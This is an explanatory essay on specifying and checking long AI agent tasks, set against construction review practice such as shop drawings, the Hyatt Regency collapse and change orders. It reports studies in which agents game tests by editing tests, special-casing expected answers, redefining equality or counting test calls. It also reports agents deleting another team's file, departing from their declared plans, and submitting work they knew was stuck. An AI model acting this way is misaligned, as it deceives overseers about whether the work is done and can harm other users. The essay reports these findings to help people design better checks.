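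OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks were broken. This time, some tests also checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass. Human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents. A missing check is presumably harder to notice than an unfair one, because no failed attempt draws attention to it.

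The programmers who made the original repairs wrote many of these tests to check one particular solution, and their colleagues could settle anything unclear by talking. When someone reuses such a test for an agent, it may require details that a correct solution doesn't need. The billing manager could make this mistake by requiring the new program to produce the old program's internal files, which no customer or printer sees. A test of the printing firm's file, however, should check for the exact layout.

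### Passing without doing the work

A bad program can pass a test by luck, but an agent can also write code just to pass the test, without meeting the requirement. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by altering the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct answer was 2, and they changed the test to expect 3. They told the agents not to change the tests and to stop if a test conflicted with the description, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

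GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which a single expected answer was wrong, but only 2.9% of similarly altered tasks from a set of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised the exact test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Some programs counted how many times the test had called them and changed their answer based on the count.

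Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce cheating:

| Change | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop and explain if a test conflicts with the description | GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% on the short problems | On the larger tasks it fell only from 66% to 54% |
| Hide the tests | Cheating fell almost to zero | Agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks |
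| Let the agent read the tests but not change them | Agents could no longer edit the tests | They could still write code for particular tests |
| Let the agent end the task by asking for a person | Fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5, and from 49% to 12% for o3 | Helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less |

These models are more than a year old. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 newer and older models cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences among the lowest rates mean little,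 but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to dismiss this way.

Gray Swan's 1% can't be compared directly with ImpossibleBench's 76%, because ImpossibleBench gave agents no honest way to pass and Gray Swan counts more kinds of behaviour as cheating. In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent asked to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. Still, the results are a good reason to choose the model carefully. The choice matters more on a long task, which offers many opportunities to cheat. With 20 independent opportunities and a 4.1% chance of cheating on each, the chance of cheating at least once is about 57%. Using several agents may add to the risk, because agents can pick up cheating from one another's work, as Vaid found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026).

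Counts of cheating depend on how researchers detect it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' work, and treats the counts as minimums because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in otherwise normal tasks, so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

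A manager can set an impossible test without meaning to. If the water company's manager requires the new program to reproduce every past bill, including those that staff adjusted by hand, the agent can pass only by writing special cases for those accounts. These would match the archive but may be wrong for the next bill. The test should instead treat any account the agent has listed for Monday as an open question, not a failure. It should also limit how many accounts the agent can list, or the agent could pass by listing every difficult one.

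The manager can also hold back a random tenth of the past bills for Monday and let the billing agent work with the rest. John Hall, who made rifles for the US government at Harpers Ferry from 1819, did something similar with gauges. According to Brand, he used 63 of them in three sets, one for the workers, one for the inspectors, and a master set to check the others when they disagreed. The twelve corrected sample bills can serve as the manager's master set, because the manager has checked each of them.

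Hall's workers could safely use gauges of the same size as the inspectors' because their whole job was to make parts fit the gauge. An agent can make its program fit the visible bills without finding the rule behind them, and the hidden bills help show whether it found the rule. Hiding only a tenth of the bills should avoid most of the loss that Zhong and colleagues saw when they hid every test, though they didn't try this.

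### Having agents write the checks

Writing good tests takes time, and the manager has only Friday afternoon to do it. In *INTERLOCK*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write both the tasks and their acceptance criteria. The researchers wanted to catch work that is correct in each part but incomplete as a whole, as when an agent books the right flight but doesn't update the schedule and the budget.

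Interlock starts from a list of obligations. Each one records the evidence for it, the group of people or things it could apply to, the condition under which it applies, and what must then be true of the finished work. The manager could write the low-income discount in this form:

- **Evidence:** the two corrected sample bills and their notes.
- **Group:** every account.
- **Condition:** the customer has the discount, and the company has replaced the meter since the last bill.
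- **Required result:** the next bill includes the discount.

A program can turn this into a test of every such account.

Interlock then reviews the criteria in two ways. The first review starts from the original obligations and checks that none were lost while the agents wrote the task and its criteria. The second uses only what the worker will receive and checks that it supports every criterion. These reviews correspond closely to the faults OpenAI found. The first should catch tests that check too little, and the second should catch tests for things nobody asked for.

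Another agent judges the finished work by opening the files and running its own calculations. In one trial, an agent had to schedule a training course and publish a list of the sessions. The schedule and list matched, but both left out two of the six employees due for training and used an instructor whose qualification would have expired four days earlier. A test that only compared the two documents would have passed them.

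Hao and colleagues tested whether careful judging matters by training a model on work that different judges had accepted. Without this training, the model completed 14.3% of tasks on a separate test of office automation. It completed 18.3% after training on work accepted by the agent that ran calculations, but 13.2% after training on work accepted by a judge that only read a text summary of the files. Both judges used the same criteria. On three other measures, training on work accepted by the text-only judge did help, but less. This evidence is indirect because it measures how useful the accepted work was for training, not how often the judges were right.

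Interlock also had the advantage of a list of obligations that existed from the start, because its agents invented both the tasks and the materials. The billing manager has to write the list, and if the manager forgets to mention the discount, a review against that list won't find it. An agent, preferably not the one that will write the program, could still save a lot of time by drafting tests from the clauses. The manager can then check whether a good program could fail each test and whether a bad one could pass. Some requirements, such as maintainable code, will still need a person to judge the finished work.

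### Smaller parts and stronger proofs

One proposal for a task that is too big to check is to split it repeatedly until someone can check each part. The billing program could become five parts that store meter readings, apply prices, apply discounts, round the charges, and write the print file. Small parts are easier to test, and a failed test shows roughly where the fault is.

However, some faults appear only when the parts run together. Suppose the part that stores readings correctly creates a new record whenever the company replaces a meter, and the discount part correctly gives the discount to every meter with a low-income mark. If neither part copies the mark from the old meter to the new one, the customer loses the discount even though both parts pass their own tests. Splitting the work therefore increases the need for Taylor's kind of go test, which runs everything together. Splitting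 suits work whose parts barely affect one another, but METR's long tasks are hard largely because their parts do affect one another.

Formal proof offers much stronger assurance about what it covers. A programmer, or an agent, writes the requirement in mathematical language and then proves that the program meets it for every possible input. A separate program called a proof checker verifies each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. For clause 22, let *x* be the exact charge in pence and *r* the rounded charge, which must be a whole number. The requirement is

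|r − x| ≤ ½, and if |r − x| = ½, then |r| > |x|

The second part makes exact half-pennies round away from zero, for credits as well as charges. A proof covers every amount, not just the ones a test happens to try. An agent also can't pass by writing code that recognises particular tests, because there are none. But the agent must not be able to change the requirement, because weakening it would have the same effect as editing a test.

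A proof that a program meets a requirement does not show that the requirement is right. Clause 23 requires the total to equal the sum of the printed lines. A program that sent every customer a bill with no lines and a total of zero would meet it, and this would be easy to prove. A more ambitious proof might show that the new program calculates the same results as the old one for every possible account. But the old program drops the low-income discount for customers with a new meter, so the proof would show that the new one does too.

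## Checking the builder's reading before work starts

A test can only reject work already done. Catching a builder's misreading of the documents is much cheaper before work starts, so designers have long asked builders to show beforehand how they understand a job.

An early record of this kind of check comes from Biddenham in Bedfordshire, where in 1522 Sir William Butler agreed with a mason, John Laverok, on a new north aisle for the parish church. Other medieval building contracts survive in their final form, but this one is a rough draft. Byng (2015), in *The Contract for the North Aisle at the Church of St James*, uses its alterations to trace how the two men negotiated before they sealed a neat copy. The draft shows where the first wording was unacceptable, which the neat copy would have left out. Going through a draft together makes the builder read each clause while a change still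 requires only rewriting the text.

Agreement on the words doesn't prove that both sides picture the same aisle, so later designers asked for drawings and physical samples as well.

### Shop drawings, samples and mock-ups

An engineer's drawing might show a steel beam of a certain size between two columns. The fabricator, the firm that makes the steelwork, then draws the beam again with its exact length and every hole, bolt and weld. This second drawing is a shop drawing, in which the builder shows how it will make a part. *The Shop Drawing Review Process*, from the Ontario Association of Architects, describes the review of such drawings as a chance to confirm that the trades have understood the requirements. Review matters most for parts made off site, because otherwise nobody may notice a mistake until the beam arrives and doesn't fit.

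Several people review each drawing. Under standard American terms, a contractor who submits a drawing confirms that they have already reviewed and approved it, as AIA Contract Documents explains in *Does a contractor need to review its subcontractors' submittals?* (2022). The architect or engineer reviews it next. On its building projects, the US National Institutes of Health prefers its staff to wait for that review before starting theirs, but schedules often require both reviews to happen at the same time, according to NIH's *Review vs Approval* (2024).

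West (2003), in *Reviewing Shop Drawings*, sets out a method developed over nearly 30 years of checking steelwork:

1. Page through the whole set to see whether it is clear and orderly.
2. Compare the plans showing where each piece goes with the engineer's own plans, including sizes, dimensions and heights.
3. Answer any questions that the detailer, who prepares the shop drawings, has written on them.
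4. Check the parts that the builder will set in concrete, such as anchor rods.
5. Go through the drawings of individual pieces, and study the first sheets most closely to see how well the detailer has grasped the job. Make short calculations for a few of the connections.
6. Copy the corrections onto every set and mark each sheet with the decision. West values this as a second look at everything.

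The fifth step relies on sampling. If the detailer has read the load tables correctly for three ordinary connections, the other ninety of the same kind are probably right too. West warns reviewers to watch for special cases, where this reasoning doesn't apply.

The reviewer's stamp covers less than most people would expect. The standard conditions that West quotes limit the architect to checking that the drawings conform to the information given and "the design concept". The contractor remains responsible for dimensions, quantities and installation instructions. The stamp doesn't normally cover safety precautions or methods of work, and approving one item doesn't approve the assembly it belongs to. Some firms tried to narrow the stamp's scope further by marking drawings "Reviewed", but according to Zweig Group's *Shop drawing liability*, courts often treat that as "Approved".

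Drawings cannot show how rough a surface feels or how neatly a bricklayer works, so designers also ask for samples. The contract conditions in a document from the City of South Bend, Indiana, define samples as physical examples that "establish standards by which the Work will be judged". A shop drawing does not set a standard under those conditions, because it only shows how the contractor proposes to meet the contract. An accepted sample is therefore an exemplar made for the job. For example, a square metre of trial brickwork can settle the mortar colour and joint shape for a whole façade.

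A full-size mock-up puts several materials together, such as a window in a piece of its wall. People can see how the parts meet and test them by spraying them with water or loading them until they break. Mock-ups are expensive, so they make the most sense for unusual details or ones the builder will repeat many times.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two walkways fell on the crowd at a dance in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, which had opened about a year earlier. Between 1,500 and 2,000 people were there, and the collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 180. At the mayor's request, the US National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, investigated the cause and published its findings as *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982).

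Three walkways crossed the lobby. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, while the third-floor walkway hung separately and stayed up. Steel rods ran down from the roof and through holes in the hollow steel beams that crossed under each walkway. A nut and washer beneath each hole held the beam up. The fourth-floor walkway had six of these connections.

In the engineer's drawings, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. The fabricator's shop drawings replaced each rod with two, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another from a point four inches further along that beam to the second floor.

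To see what this changed, let *P* be the load that one walkway puts on one rod, and work upwards from the bottom.

- **One continuous rod.** The nut under the second-floor beam holds up *P*, and the rod above it carries *P*. The rod passes through the fourth-floor beam without adding any load to it. The nut under the fourth-floor beam therefore holds up only its own walkway, *P*. Above that nut, the rod carries 2*P*.
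- **Two rods.** The lower rod ends at the fourth-floor beam and pulls it down with a force of *P*. The beam also carries its own walkway, another *P*. The nut on the upper rod must therefore hold up 2*P*, and the rod above it carries 2*P*.

The rods and the roof carry the same loads either way. Only the force between the fourth-floor beam and its nut doubles. The same thing happens when two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the other's ankles. The rope holds the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands hold twice as much.

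The investigators measured the strength of the connection by loading specially made copies and pieces of the wreckage until they failed. These are their figures in kips, an American unit of 1,000 pounds of force:

| Fourth-floor connection | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Load required for design by the city's building code | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Breaking strength expected, with a safety factor of 1.67 | 33.9 | 68 |
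| Average breaking strength estimated from tests | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Tested strength as a share of the strength expected | 60% | 27% |

So the original connection was also too weak to meet the building code, although the National Bureau of Standards concluded that it would have held the people there that evening. As built, the walkways could barely support their own weight. The most heavily loaded connection had an estimated average strength of 18.2 kips and carried an estimated 18.9 kips from the structure alone. People added at most another 2.5 kips. The collapse probably began at a different connection, but once any of the six failed, the others could not carry its load.

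Poor workmanship and materials played no significant part. The finished steelwork generally matched the shop drawings, so an inspector comparing the two would have found little wrong.

### How the change passed review

In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the loss of the engineers' licences. Daniel Duncan, who ran the structural work for the engineering firm G.C.E., testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens Steel, to design the connection. But his final drawings left out loads shown on his sketches and made the connection look finished. Havens assumed that he had designed it, so neither firm calculated its strength.

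Havens then proposed the two rods because of what the court called "certain fabricating problems". The opinion doesn't explain them, but one was probably that a continuous rod needs a long thread for a nut to get halfway up it. According to *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* (Bernhardt, 2016), G.C.E. approved the idea conditionally and asked for a formal request, which Havens never sent. The change appeared in the shop drawings instead.

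A G.C.E. technician compared the sizes and materials with the design, noticed the change from one rod to two and asked Duncan about it. Duncan answered that two rods were "basically the same as the one rod concept". That was true of the loads on the rods but not of the load on the connection. Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* points out that G.C.E.'s policy required more than a technician's check for a connection whose failure could bring down the structure. The drawings still went back with the stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect.

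The engineers had at least two more chances to catch the problem. One of the architects testified to asking Duncan whether the new arrangement was sound and being told that it was. The engineers argued that the conversation had been about appearance, but the court found that hard to believe. Then part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium. G.C.E. reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel.

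A reviewer can tell whether a design is strong enough only by redoing the calculations. The technician found the change by comparing the new drawing with the original, but nobody did the few lines of arithmetic that would have shown the change mattered. The comparison also could not have shown that the original design was too weak.

Extra reviewers don't help much if they rely on one another. If three reviewers each miss one fault in five and work independently, fewer than one fault in a hundred will get past all three (0.2³ = 0.8%). If the second and third rely on the first one's approval, one in five will still get through.

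The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) 2022 code addresses the confusion between Duncan and Havens. For every connection, the designer must state whether the drawings show the complete design, a detailer is to choose or complete it from reference tables, or an engineer working for the fabricator is to design it. In the last case, the fabricator must submit sample calculations for each type of connection. The designer confirms in writing that these meet the requirements, or explains what to change, before anyone prepares the full set of drawings.

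### When an agent submits a plan

Many harnesses can make an agent read the files, write a plan and wait for a person's approval before it changes anything. In Amazon's Kiro, the design document and task list can serve as the plan. Reviewing a plan is only worth doing if people can recognise a bad one and the agent follows a good one, and the evidence on both is mixed.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents as everyday assistants, found that users could repair flawed plans but could also damage good ones. Taking part in the planning made them no better at judging when to trust the agent. Explanations may help with that, since people in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) judged a model's plans more accurately when the model explained them, though their trust in it hardly changed. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often people approve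 an agent's plan without reading it. Participants in the first study tended to trust the agent, so it would be unwise to assume this is rare.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by agents to fix faults in real software. The standard plan told the agent to find the fault, reproduce it with a test, repair it and test the repair. All four models fixed more faults with this plan than without one, and repeating the plan every five steps helped further. Leaving out a step could give worse results than having no plan, although much of this effect came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, because it produced malformed commands in hundreds of runs. Adding a sensible step, such as running the existing tests first, also made some models less successful, so a manager who tries to improve a sound plan may make it worse.

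Those plans came from the researchers, but Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three openly available models write their own plans and carry them out in an ordinary agent loop. On programming tasks, the models completed every step in the planned order in only 12 to 25% of runs. For one model, Qwen3.6, the share fell from 22% for plans of four or five steps to about 4% for plans of more than ten. This measure is strict, since one skipped step counts as a failure, and an agent that discovers something new may be right to depart from its plan. But when software enforced the structure of the plan, the share of programming tasks solved rose from 36% to 44%.

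No person had approved any of these plans, and stronger models may follow theirs more closely. Still, an approved plan records only what the agent intended, and the agent may later do something else. The harness can keep the agent closer to the plan by repeating it or releasing one step at a time. Before the agent writes any code, the manager can also ask it to list where it expects to depart from the requirements. This improved results in Wang and Zhang's experiment.

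### One bill on Friday afternoon

Before the long run begins, the water company's manager asks the agent to restate the task in its own words, provide a plan, and produce one finished bill.

The instructions repeat the tariff's rule that when the price changes during a billing period, a customer's use is split between the old and new prices by the number of days each applied. But the old program stores each quarter's use as three equal monthly amounts, and the agent plans to use those, charging each calendar month at the price in force on its last day.

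For the sample, the manager invents a customer who uses 36 cubic metres between 1 January and 31 March, a period of 90 days. The price rises from £2.00 to £2.20 per cubic metre on 16 March, so there are 74 days at the old price and 16 at the new one. The right charge is

36 × (74/90) × £2.00 + 36 × (16/90) × £2.20 = £59.20 + £14.08 = £73.28

The agent's method charges the whole of March at the new price:

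24 × £2.00 + 12 × £2.20 = £74.40

| Submission | What the agent sends | Does it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "When a price changes, I will divide the charge by days." | No. It repeats the instruction correctly |
| Plan | Step 23 of 60: "Charge each month's use at the price on its last day." | Yes, if the manager reads step 23 and compares it with the tariff |
| Working sample | A bill for £74.40 | Yes, if the manager has already worked out £73.28 |

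The restatement takes a minute to read and would show if the agent had misunderstood the purpose of the job or missed a whole requirement. But an agent can repeat an instruction accurately and then fail to apply it. The plan covers far more of the work than one bill does, but the manager can easily skim past the crucial line. To produce the bill, the agent has to turn the instruction into an amount of money, which the manager can check with a calculator.

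A bill for £74.40 looks reasonable, so a manager who hadn't done the sum would probably approve it. The date needs the same care as in the earlier tariff examples, because both methods would have given £74.40 if the price had risen on 2 March. The agent also shouldn't have the answer in advance.

Correcting this mistake on Friday takes one sentence. The twelve example bills would probably reveal it eventually, because one of them has a price change on the last day of the period, but by then the code for refunds and discounts might also depend on monthly amounts, or the agent might add an exception just for the bills that failed.

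The agent revises its plan and sends a new bill, this time for £73.28. The manager keeps that bill to test the finished program, just as an architect keeps an approved panel of brickwork on site to judge the rest of the wall.

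## Handling questions and changes during the work

Some questions will come up only once the work has begun, however carefully the manager and the agent go through the plan on Friday. A designer who has left needs a way to receive and answer these questions and to change the instructions, and everyone needs to know which instructions are current.

### Sites run by letter

Antonio da Sangallo the Younger, whose office posted the staircase drawings to the pope, had far more sites than he could visit. According to *The Drawings of Antonio da Sangallo the Younger* (Frommel, 1994), he headed all the major building projects of the Papal State from around 1520. Donetti argues that he controlled distant sites by letter and seems to have learned some of his methods from the papal bureaucracy, whose mail was growing quickly. Donetti's main examples are drawings sent to the pope or between Sangallo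 and a cousin, so they are better evidence of how he explained a design by post than of how he answered a foreman.

Sangallo also wrote notes on his drawings. Frommel thinks these were partly for the many assistants who had to complete or carry out his sketches. On one drawing for St Peter's, Sangallo noted that it was to be used above certain pilasters when the time came to make the large architraves, so an assistant with that sheet did not have to ask where or when to use it.

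### Requests for information and change orders

Builders now send the designer formal questions about the documents as requests for information. If a drawing shows a pipe running through a beam, the contractor sends a numbered question that identifies the drawing, gives the date when work will stop without an answer, and often suggests a solution. Subcontractors normally send their questions through the main contractor, so that everyone works from the same answers. An answer can explain the documents, but it can't by itself change the price or the completion date.

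If the work itself has to change, someone must issue an instruction that records the change. The American Institute of Architects' standard conditions of 2017 provide three kinds:

| Instruction | Who signs it | Price and time |
|---|---|---|
| Change order | Client, contractor and architect | All three agree them in advance |
| Construction change directive | Client and architect | The contractor starts work, and the parties settle them afterwards |
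| Minor change | Architect alone | No adjustment |

The parties can price a change by agreeing on a lump sum, using the unit prices already in the contract, or paying the actual cost plus a fee. The contractor gets more time only if the change delays the whole job. If it adds four days to the plastering and the plasterers have six days to spare, the completion date doesn't change.

If a change affects the rest of the building, a price for the added piece alone is not enough. In about 1506 Pope Julius II had his architect Bramante add a storey to the Cortile del Belvedere, a huge Vatican courtyard already under construction. The extra storey endangered an already precarious structure, according to Frommel's *Antonio da Sangallo the Younger and the Practice of Architecture* (2000).

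The architect who answers a question may also have caused it. In the discussion by Spencer and colleagues, Wickersham points out that when a nineteenth-century architect admitted an error in the drawings, the contractor became entitled to more money from the architect's client. That is a good reason to keep a written record of the question and the answer.

### Which document counts

Some contracts set an order of precedence for their documents in case two of them conflict. The standard clause in US federal building contracts puts the specifications above the drawings. The American Institute of Architects' conditions don't rank the documents but treat them as complementary, so a requirement in one is as binding as if it were in all of them, and the architect interprets the documents when they conflict. A ranking resolves a conflict quickly but may give the wrong answer, since the higher-ranked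 clause could be left over from another job. The builder should therefore report a conflict even when the ranking settles it.

Record drawings show what the contractor actually built. The contractor marks every change on a set of drawings at the site and hands over the set when the work is finished. Someone who drills into a wall ten years later needs to know where the pipe is, and the architect's original drawing may show it somewhere else.

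Sangallo did something similar with old designs. Donetti reports that Sangallo wrote on the back of one for the Sistine Chapel ceiling that "it wasn't made like this" and that Michelangelo had later painted figures there. He sometimes labelled a design too late. On a sheet for the church at Loreto, he could write only that he didn't know where it was for or whose it was. Parts of Bramante's wooden model of St Peter's were obsolete even before construction began.

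Programmers call this problem specification drift. A specification that is accurate on Friday may be wrong by Sunday because the agent changed its approach or the manager answered a question in a message without updating the document. The next agent may then rely on the document over the code, as agents usually did in the study of out-of-date instruction files that Abdo and Brom cite. The simplest protection is to consider a question answered only when the answer is in the specification.

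### What incomplete documents cost

Spencer says architects still imagine ideal projects that turn out exactly as the bid documents describe, but "invariably they do not." Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimated the cost of such departures on highway paving contracts in California. Firms bid unit prices on the state's estimated quantities, much as they would with a bill of quantities. The economists compared the bids with the state's final payments, including change orders, then used a model of competitive bidding to separate the firms' profit margins from their adaptation costs, which are the costs of disrupting the work and arguing over new terms.

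Adaptation costs came to between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid, or $750,000 to $1.4 million on a $10 million contract, which was much more than the profit margins. Nobody records these costs directly, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model. If the estimate is roughly right, firms that expect changes add the cost to their bids, so the client pays for incomplete documents from the start.

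This doesn't mean every client should pay for a complete design. In an earlier theoretical paper, *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), Bajari and Tadelis treat the amount of design work and the form of payment as choices that go together. Under a fixed price, the contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it works hard to cut costs, but every change means a new negotiation. Under a cost-plus contract, the client pays the actual cost and a fee, so the contractor has little reason to economise but also little reason to resist changes. A simple job therefore suits a thorough design and a fixed price, while a complex job that is likely to change suits a less complete design and cost-plus.

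In a simplified version, suppose a fixed price would save £50,000 through better incentives, but renegotiating a change would waste £200,000. The fixed price is better only if the chance of a change is below 25%.

Wickersham describes a shift of this kind in American building since the 1970s. Clients once waited for complete drawings before inviting bids, but now often bring in a construction manager on the first day and pay on a cost-plus basis. The theory would explain this if buildings had become harder to describe in advance, though Spencer doubts that contracting has become more complex.

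People who use agents mostly pay by the token, which is close to a cost-plus contract. An agent won't negotiate the price of a change, but the user still pays for the discarded work and loses the time spent on it.

### Whether agents notice and ask

An agent has to notice a gap before it can ask about it. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* with the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They used a language model to shorten each description, leaving out details such as error messages and code. Some agents worked from the short version alone. Others had to question a second model, which played the user and had the full description. Asking raised the share of problems solved by up to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full description.

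When the agents were free to choose, most asked badly or hardly at all. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even with instructions that asking was critical to success. Llama 3.1 asked questions on 94% of the short descriptions and 93% of the full ones, so its questions didn't indicate that anything was missing. Claude Sonnet 4 was much better at telling the two apart, asking on 82% of the short descriptions and 3% of the full ones. But with a more neutral instruction, it asked on only 56% of the short descriptions, so a designer who wants questions should say so plainly.

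The gaps in those tasks were visible from the start. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and an agent would find most of them only by starting work. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the programming tasks when it was given all the missing information. When it had to ask for that information, it solved 39% and 9%.

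Opus asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the programming tasks. With a 60% chance of catching each gap, an agent would catch all four independent gaps in a task only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that no one could fill by guessing and that made success impossible if left unfilled, so missing a gap should matter less in ordinary work.

Inviting questions on Friday won't solve this. When Opus had only the task description and couldn't look at the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps. Sometimes it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. Training may help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised it for useless ones, and it got better at both asking questions and solving tasks.

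Newer models have also had trouble when they must ask all their questions first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every test on 67 tasks. It scored 87.5% when asked to explain the requirements, so some of its failures probably came from how it built the software rather than from what it asked. People don't identify every requirement early either. In the records of the real jobs, nearly a third of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the conversation.

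A missing prohibition may be especially hard to notice, because nothing breaks when the agent ignores it. In an *AM-Bench* (2026) task to create a storage bucket, researchers left out a constraint. Agents finished the job but broke the constraint in 49 of 60 runs, and no run succeeded.

Many of the questions agents ask waste the designer's time. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, collected 609 questions. Only 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a sensible filter that generates programs based on different possible answers and asks the user the question only if the programs behave differently. On a set of programming problems, it chose questions more accurately than the methods it was compared with.

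### When an answer still helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They used tasks from which Pu, Lee and Sehwag (2026), in *LHAW*, had removed a piece of information, and supplied that piece at a set point in the work, whether or not the agent had asked. These are the percentages of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts:

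| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in short tasks with online tools | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Source of data, in the same kind of task | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, in software repairs | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| A rule or limit, in software repairs | 56 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

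In the short tasks, an answer about the goal was almost worthless by the halfway point. In software repairs, late answers still helped a good deal, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo other actions. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

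Left to themselves, the models asked questions late or not at all. Each worked on 100 office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 of them, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, with the first coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### When the requirements change

Sometimes the designer interrupts the agent. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved agents' work partway through programming tasks and continued each one twice from the same point, once as before and once after a change to something such as the goal, a colleague's code or the tools. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. The other 16 systems also all did worse after a change.

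To succeed after a change, an agent had to meet the new requirements and keep any earlier work that was still valid. Ordinary tests can miss a failure to do this. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a feature that a colleague had added while the agent was working, and all 39 original tests still passed. None of the 17 systems earned any credit on tasks where the agent needed to re-collect evidence that had gone out of date. The strongest systems handled late changes worse than early ones.

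Problems can also build up over a series of requests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Huang et al., 2026), agents could complete most requests separately, but only about half of the twenty-request chains made from them. The paper attributes this to mistakes that the agents didn't notice and then built on. A designer who sends a change should therefore say what is new, what stays in force, and which results the agent must check again. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether such a note helps, but it addresses the failures they found.

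### A question on Saturday

The water company's manager had planned to be out of reach until Monday, but now agrees to check for messages every six hours. A question that arrives at a random moment will wait three hours on average.

On Saturday morning the agent finds that the old program adds two standing charges, the fixed part of the bill, for a property with two water meters. The company's published tariff allows one per property. The instructions rank the twelve corrected bills above the old program but don't mention the tariff, so the agent can't tell from the ranking whether to follow the program or the tariff. Refunds, discounts and the layout of the bill all depend on the answer, and a wrong guess would take 20 hours to fix.

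Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong. Asking costs 3 hours, and guessing costs 20*p* hours on average. Asking pays when

20*p* > 3, or *p* > 15%

The threshold is the cost of asking divided by the cost of a wrong guess, so it changes with the work:

| Situation | Cost of asking | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops and waits | 3 hours | 20 hours | 15% |
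| The agent does other work while it waits | Half an hour | 20 hours | 2.5% |
| The rule is a single setting that is easy to change | 3 hours | 4 hours | 75% |
| The question is about the wording of an internal message | 3 hours | 5 minutes | Never |

Guessing is more attractive when work takes little effort and can be undone. If the manager tells the agent to keep each doubtful rule in one place, a wrong guess may take only a few hours to correct. The agent can then guess, record what it assumed and list the affected accounts for Monday. If a correction would take less than three hours, waiting for an answer is never worthwhile, even when the guess is certain to be wrong.

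The calculation assumes that an answer always prevents the mistake. In *PersonaCUABench*, when agents asked about a requirement the user had left out of a request for action, they then met it in 14 of 20 cases. If answers prevent the mistake 70% of the time, the threshold rises from 15% to about 21%. The agent's estimate of *p* may also be poor, so the manager adds a fixed rule that the agent must ask whenever two sources disagree about an amount of money and a correction would take more than three hours.

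The agent thinks its guess has a 40% chance of being wrong, so guessing would cost 8 hours on average. It asks at nine o'clock and works on the print file in the meantime. At noon the manager confirms that each property should have one standing charge, and sends the answer as a numbered change:

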